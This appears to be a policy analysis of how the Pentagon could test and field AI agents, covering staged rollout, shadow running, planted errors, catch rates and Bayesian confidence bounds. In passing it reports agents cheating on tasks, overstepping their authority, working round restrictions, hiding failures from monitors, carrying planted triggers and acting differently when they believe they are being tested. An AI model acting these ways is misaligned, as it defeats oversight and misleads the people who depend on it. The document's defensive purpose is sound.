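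The agents sometimes cheated too, and an AI monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them, because the agents' underlying model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not.

Engineers could use these methods on the faults involving the snow-covered trucks and the maintenance scheduler, since testers know how to measure both. But nobody could build a test for the cyber-defence agent's trigger without already suspecting what the trigger was.

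### A small remainder at military scale

A few per cent can be a small or a large remainder, depending on how often agents face the situation that causes trouble. Suppose that each of the 60,000 or so agents on GenAI.mil met one temptation a year like those in Anthropic's sandbox test. If they all behaved like Mythos 5, the expected number of incidents would be

60,000 × 0.39 = 23,400 a year

At Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1 per cent, there would be 1,860 incidents a year, or about five a day. That is a great improvement, and it may be good enough for agents that prepare travel claims. But if one incident in 1,000 did serious harm, there would still be about two of those a year. Real temptations may be much rarer than this estimate assumes, and an agent that prepares travel claims may never encounter one. The Pentagon would have to count them to find out.

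Monitoring of real use gives lower figures. Anthropic found certain kinds of unwanted behaviour by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task. At that rate, a model that troops use 5,000 times a day would behave this way less than once every two days, if each use produced one output. But the figure includes only behaviour the monitors recognised, and military users may put models under pressure more often than Anthropic's users do.

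A successful correction also makes the next one harder. Once a failure rate has fallen from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, engineers need more than 30 times as many uses to collect the same number of examples. The failures that remain may be the hardest to detect. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 10 per cent of tasks in ways that a monitor detects, and in another 1 per cent in ways that it misses. If training removes 99 per cent of the first group and leaves the second unchanged, the measured rate falls a hundredfold, from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while the true rate falls only tenfold, from 11 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The monitor then misses ten of every eleven remaining failures.

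The expected number of incidents can also mislead, because copies of the same model share any misaligned tendency that remains after correction, and one situation could trigger it in many of them at once. An average of five incidents a day might mean months with few or no incidents, followed by hundreds on the first day of a war.

### What operators can teach a model

Operators know a great deal that vendors don't, such as what a burnt-out tank looks like through a particular camera or why a route on the map is impassable. When operators can see the right answer and write it down, as with errors in identifying snow-covered trucks, engineers can train the model on it.

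Simple approval is much less reliable. The staff in the earlier example, who fully check one answer in 50, will reject a wrong answer for being wrong only 1.4 per cent of the time. Suppose they also reject 2 per cent of correct answers because the news is unwelcome or the wording is clumsy. If wrong answers are always pleasant and well written, staff will approve them more often than correct ones, and training on that approval will favour wrong answers. This can happen even when staff are diligent and honest, because it is easier for them to tell whether they like an answer than whether it is true.

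Commands could get better feedback by asking operators to report what happened rather than whether they were satisfied. They could also have people with more time and better evidence judge a sample of cases later. For the maintenance scheduler, engineers could inspect some of the aircraft whose inspections it had recommended postponing. This would use up much of the labour the tool was supposed to save, and some results would arrive after the vendor had replaced the model.

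If the cyber-defence agent ignores an intrusion that operators never see, they will give it a good rating for a night without alerts, and training on those ratings would reward it for staying silent.

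## Staged fielding with automatic recording and planted failures

A commander could keep the old intrusion detector running for some months after the agent replaces it, record what each system reports, and have somebody investigate every difference. If the old detector reported an intrusion that the agent ignored, the agent's score would then fall, even if its operators had noticed nothing unusual.

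Staged fielding is one way to design early use as a test. Its supporters accept that early users meet conditions no test range supplies, but also that users miss some faults and don't report others. They would therefore make the fielding produce the evidence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the US Air Force requested from the country's main scientific advisory body, makes the fullest case for doing this with military AI. It recommends "field to learn", in which qualified testers first put a system through rigorous bench tests. Users then receive it, and developers improve it from their feedback, with further testing for every update. Hegseth's AI memo also involves early users and updates but treats testing as a possible obstacle. The Academies would lean towards caution until the Air Force has more experience.

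The Pentagon's testers have also moved towards this approach. The test office plans to use early-release data and built-in diagnostics, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams to field AI in phases and keep measuring it afterwards. But the guidebook leaves generative AI, and most of its guidance on reinforcement learning, to later editions.

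### Running the new system beside the old one

A model that runs alongside the old process without acting can fail with little harm. People can also compare it with the old process, which makes them more likely to notice its failures. Project Maven's team did part of this. According to the National Academies, users accepted a model only after they and the team agreed that it performed adequately under operational conditions compared with the existing systems that had no AI. Developers of driverless cars go further by having some cars record data whenever the AI and the human driver disagree, which picks out the moments most worth studying.

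Engineers who reviewed only the cases where the person and the model disagreed would miss mistakes that both made, including those the person accepted after they had stopped thinking independently. They would also need to examine a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

The method works better for a model that labels photographs than for an agent that works for hours, because if the agent's first action never takes effect, there is no real result for its second to respond to. The method is also expensive, because the four or five people who compiled US Transportation Command's morning report would have to go on compiling it. An adversary who had planted a trigger in the cyber-defence agent would have good reason to wait until the old detector was switched off. A command could keep the old detector running permanently on part of the network, without disclosing which part.

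### Widening authority in steps

Staged fielding gives a failure more chances to occur while the harm is still tolerable. A planning agent might begin by drafting plans that nobody uses. Staff might then use its plans after checking them, and later let it act alone on things they can undo, such as booking a training range. Only then would it direct part of a real operation. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests limiting either the capabilities or the users at first, and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. Commanders should set the thresholds before a stage begins, because afterwards they will be under pressure to explain away a bad result.

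The length of a stage should depend on the number of uses rather than the time elapsed. By the rule of three, a headquarters would need 3,000 tasks without a breach to be confident that the agent exceeds its authority less than once in 1,000 tasks. At 50 tasks a day, that would take 60 days, twice as long as the agent's model would last if the Pentagon replaced it every month.

The National Academies expect continued good performance on low-risk tasks to make users more confident about high-risk ones. Users probably will become more confident, but they could then give a model more authority than a year of easy tasks justifies. Each stage needs to add some of the next stage's conditions, such as jamming, ambiguous orders or a task with no permitted solution, while people still check the results.

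The guidebook also describes a way to limit harm while a model is acting. A separate decision module checks the situation, and may also check the model's output. It switches to a simpler, more dependable system if, for example, the situation was rare in training or the output is outside the usual range. Testers then have to make sure the module detects problems in time and that switching doesn't cause new ones. The module could stop a drone from making a wild turn, but it would probably not help with the maintenance scheduler, whose recommendations all look ordinary.

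### Recording what happened and replaying it

With automatic recording, a tired user doesn't have to write a report, which would help with faults like the F-35 resets that pilots leave out of theirs. It also helps engineers trace a fault if the record includes the model's version, its instructions, its inputs and what the operator did next. The National Academies would require Air Force aircraft and other platforms that use AI to record data from their sensors and controls and send it back in a form engineers can use for retraining. The recorder should be outside the model's control, because a planning agent that got round a restriction might leave that step out of its own log.

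Forward units may not have the bandwidth for this. A single video stream at five megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day. The Academies therefore expect that some units will need computers and trained staff in the field to retrain and retest models, then pass the changes to a central system when they can. Units could then be running different versions of the same model, and engineers would have to keep a record for each.

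Engineers can replay stored field data through every new version before release to find regressions and returning faults, which makes repairs more likely to last. The replays also indicate how much of the old model's record still applies to the new one. For mission-critical and safety-critical systems, especially those that can kill, the Academies want a short operational test before each substantial update. They expect later updates to need less testing than early ones.

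Testing need not be slow. One of Maven's contractors built a system that cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours, using test data that the vendor had not seen. But such tools measured the accuracy of the model alone, mostly at recognising images, and did not yet cover the whole system of sensors, software and people. A recording also can't react when a new agent makes a different choice from the old one, so testers need a simulation for those cases.

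### Simulating the crisis

A simulation can create conditions that don't arise in peacetime use. The Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more trials in the models than on the physical ranges, including trials in weather that isn't occurring at the range that day.

The guidebook warns against using only design of experiments to choose these trials, because that method assumes that behaviour changes smoothly between the combinations tested. This is mostly true of an aircraft, but a trained model may fail abruptly between two conditions it handled well. The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers or their software use the result of each trial to choose the next, moving towards conditions in which the model did worse.

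The National Academies also want independent teams to attack models throughout their service, which should expose weaknesses that an honest developer would never think of. But the Academies concede in their summary that even the best current tests may not detect some planted triggers before they activate. Simulated crises are therefore only a partial answer for the cyber-defence agent, and a model that recognises tests could behave well during them too.

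If one of these trials, or a real failure, shows that the latest version is worse, rolling back to the earlier one gives engineers time to look for the cause. The command has to keep the earlier version and compatible software ready, and rehearse the switch. If every version has the same fault, the old process may be the only safe fallback, so the command must also keep enough people who know how to run it.

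### Planting failures to measure the catch rate

Airport X-ray machines can add a false image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. The machine reveals that the weapon was false if the screener flags the bag, and records a miss if the screener lets it pass. Supervisors can then calculate what share of the false weapons each screener catches. They can't do this with real weapons, because they don't know how many got through.

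A command could do the same with AI by having software occasionally replace a correct output with a wrong one, such as a summary that omits a cable, and record what the operator did. The software would have to restore the correct version before anyone acted on the wrong one. Planting errors in a targeting cell may be too dangerous outside an exercise.

Suppose testers plant 40 errors over a month and operators report 12 of them. The estimated catch rate is

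12 / 40 = 30%

With only 40 planted errors, the true reporting rate could be from about 17 to 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If operators also reported six real errors that month, the best estimate of the total number of real errors is 6 / 0.3, or 20, so about 14 went unreported.

The catch rate also helps in judging a month with no reports at all. With 150,000 uses and perfect reporting, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 50,000. With a catch rate of 30 per cent, the limit is

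3 / (0.3 × 150,000) = 1 in 15,000

and at the lowest plausible catch rate it is about 1 in 8,500. A commander might still be satisfied with that, and would at least know how much of the apparent safety came from people failing to notice.

Planted errors can also show why operators fail to report them. If the software records that operators never opened the original cable, they probably need more time or a reason to look. If they opened it, saw the problem and didn't report it, the reporting system needs attention. An officer who rapidly accepts one Maven conclusion after another would probably accept a planted error too, and would learn of the mistake the same day.

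Forty planted errors among 150,000 outputs would hardly change how often operators see a mistake. Planting many more would keep operators alert, but it would also produce more false alarms and make the measured detection rate too high for a system whose real errors are rare. If supervisors punished every miss, operators would soon reject good outputs to protect themselves.

### How much confidence a safe stage earns

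Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how far safe use at one stage justifies more use at the next. Their main example is a fleet of driverless vehicles. Let P be the chance, judged before use begins, that the system has no fault of the dangerous kind. Suppose it then gets through N uses without a mishap, and the next stage will have k times as many uses. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first N. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the next stage passes safely is

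[P + (1 − P) × x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest chance of a safe next stage. As with the ceiling on the failure rate of repaired software, this worst case lies between a very dangerous system and a nearly harmless one. If P is 82 per cent and the next stage is the same size as the last, the worst-case value of x is about 0.475, and the chance that the next stage is safe is at least 95 per cent.

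The table gives the P that a decision-maker needs at the start for three levels of confidence in the next stage.

| Size of next stage compared with the safe record | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

If the next stage is 100 times as large as the record of past use, confidence in it comes almost entirely from what people believed before use began. Smaller steps require much less prior confidence. A commander who starts at even odds that the system has no dangerous fault, and wants 95 per cent confidence that each step will pass without a mishap, can increase total use by a fifth at a time and reach a tenfold increase in 13 steps. One who starts at 82 per cent can double the total each time and needs only four. Even with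 small steps, a system that began with a 50 per cent chance of having a dangerous fault may still have up to a 50 per cent chance of eventually causing a mishap.

Earned confidence also runs out sooner when the operator adds users. In one of their examples, five vehicles run safely for two years, and prior confidence is high enough to justify five times that much further use. That would last the same five vehicles ten years, but it lasts about ten months if the operator adds ten vehicles a month. The Pentagon can add users to a language model much faster than that.

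Strigini (2025) uses an imaginary airliner to show why early use should be limited even after good tests. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified types crash at most once in ten million flights, but testers have misjudged the other 10 per cent, which crash once in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a risk of about

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 1,000

Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the tests were wrong. If the new type completes 500 flights safely, the risk on the next flight falls to about 1 in 135,000 by Bayes' theorem, because a type that crashed once in 100 flights would almost certainly have crashed by then. But if the misjudged types crashed once in 10,000 flights, 500 safe flights would lower the risk very little. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima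 nuclear plant as cases in which costly safety assessments were badly wrong.

It is hard to justify a value for P for military AI. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of having no dangerous fault is plausible for a very simple system, but not generally for the complex, trained software that drives a car. They suggest seeking confidence that the failure rate is below some small limit instead, which requires gathering other evidence alongside safe use. A high P is more plausible for a simple guard around the model. Engineers may be able to verify that the guard prevents the planning agent from ever releasing a weapon, even if they can't verify the agent.

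Like the earlier reliability formulas, this one assumes a stable operational profile, so a record from exercises doesn't carry over to war. After an update, the old record still counts if engineers can show convincingly that the new version is no less safe. One mishap during the early stages removes the confidence entirely, which is harsh but sensible when the system was supposed to have almost no mishaps.

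### Evidence so far, and what it costs

Several of these methods have worked separately. Israeli data recorders exposed Patriot's clock fault, and OpenAI's close monitoring of limited use exposed a model that kept working round restrictions. Bishop and colleagues point out that airlines have had to report and analyse serious incidents for decades, and that accident rates have fallen throughout. Better aircraft and training must account for some of the fall. The Academies' account of how driverless-car developers combine recording, replay and simulation comes largely from a briefing by Nvidia, which sells the equipment.

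Few weapons programmes have tried this approach, so they provide much less evidence. In December 2025 GAO compared Pentagon test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test repeatedly, use detailed digital copies of the product, and collect users' views throughout. The policies included some of these practices for software and urgent purchases, but largely omitted them for major programmes and the middle tier of acquisition, which together account for most weapons spending. GAO also examined eight programmes and found no evidence that any had used the practices in testing. The programmes were mostly for conventional weapons, and GAO did not assess Hegseth's November reforms, which came after it had drafted its report.

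GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly that the Pentagon and the armed services write these practices into their policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. New policies would help only if testers could also get the data. Air Force testers told GAO that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation because the original contract had not secured them. Nearly half of the programmes had not consulted testers when they planned the purchase. For an AI model that its vendor replaces every few months, a year's delay would make the data useless, so the Pentagon would have to write access to logs and earlier versions into the first contract.

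The approach also needs trained staff. In 2023 the National Academies found that the operational units due to receive AI had nobody trained to monitor, retrain or recertify it, and suggested placing some testers in those units. The guidebook adds that the Pentagon would have to keep and fund test teams that it normally shrinks or disbands after fielding. That is hard to reconcile with the recent cuts at the test office. The National Academies also warn that leaders often underestimate the time, money and expert staff that such work takes.

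Secrecy also makes the logs harder to study. A log from a targeting cell contains the intelligence that the cell was using, so only people with the right clearances can study it, and only on approved computers. The vendor's best engineers may lack those clearances. Under the guidebook, testers should resolve problems of classification, privacy and ownership before they use such data. Sending engineers a version with the sensitive details removed would be quicker, but one of those details might have caused the failure.

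### When planted errors are the wrong kind

If real errors are harder to see than planted ones, relying on the catch rate for planted errors makes the system look safer than it is. Testers will tend to plant errors they can imagine, with a clear right answer, and misalignment may be much less obvious. If operators catch 30 per cent of planted errors but would notice only 1 per cent of a model's concealed misbehaviour, a month without reports would rule out only rates above 1 in 500, rather than all those above 1 in 15,000.

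Testers can reduce this problem by planting different kinds of failure and reporting a separate catch rate for each. For the maintenance scheduler, they could secretly give one squadron a version with a known bias towards postponing inspections, have independent engineers correct every unsafe recommendation before it took effect, and count the weeks until anyone noticed the pattern. For the planning agent, they could remove a step from its log during an exercise. A low catch rate would be informative even if the imitation was imperfect, because people who miss a crude bias will almost certainly miss a subtle one. A high catch rate would be much weaker evidence, because planted errors cannot measure how well people would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

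### When the last stage is different

A model that can tell when its actions have real effects might behave well at every stage except the last. In peralice's experiment, labelling a task as a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat less. However, the Claude models responsible for the break-ins behaved worse when they thought they were in a simulation.

Testers could look for either problem at the boundary between two stages. Using tasks that can be undone, they could decide at random whether the agent's action takes effect, and label half of the tasks as exercises regardless of which are real. If labels affected the agent as strongly as they affected Fable 5.2, it would cheat on about 7 of 100 tasks with the label and 34 of 100 without it, a difference that is easy to see. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a real war has many signs that a label can't reproduce, including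 the news.

Staging can still limit the damage from a fault that appears only in a real operation. Suppose an agent in wartime exceeds its authority in one task out of 50, and each headquarters gives it ten tasks a day. If 100 headquarters start using it on the first day of a war, they can expect 20 incidents that day. If one headquarters starts alone, it can expect its first incident after about five days, and the other 99 can wait for the result. Waiting helps only if somebody recognises that incident, and it leaves most headquarters without the agent at the start of the war.
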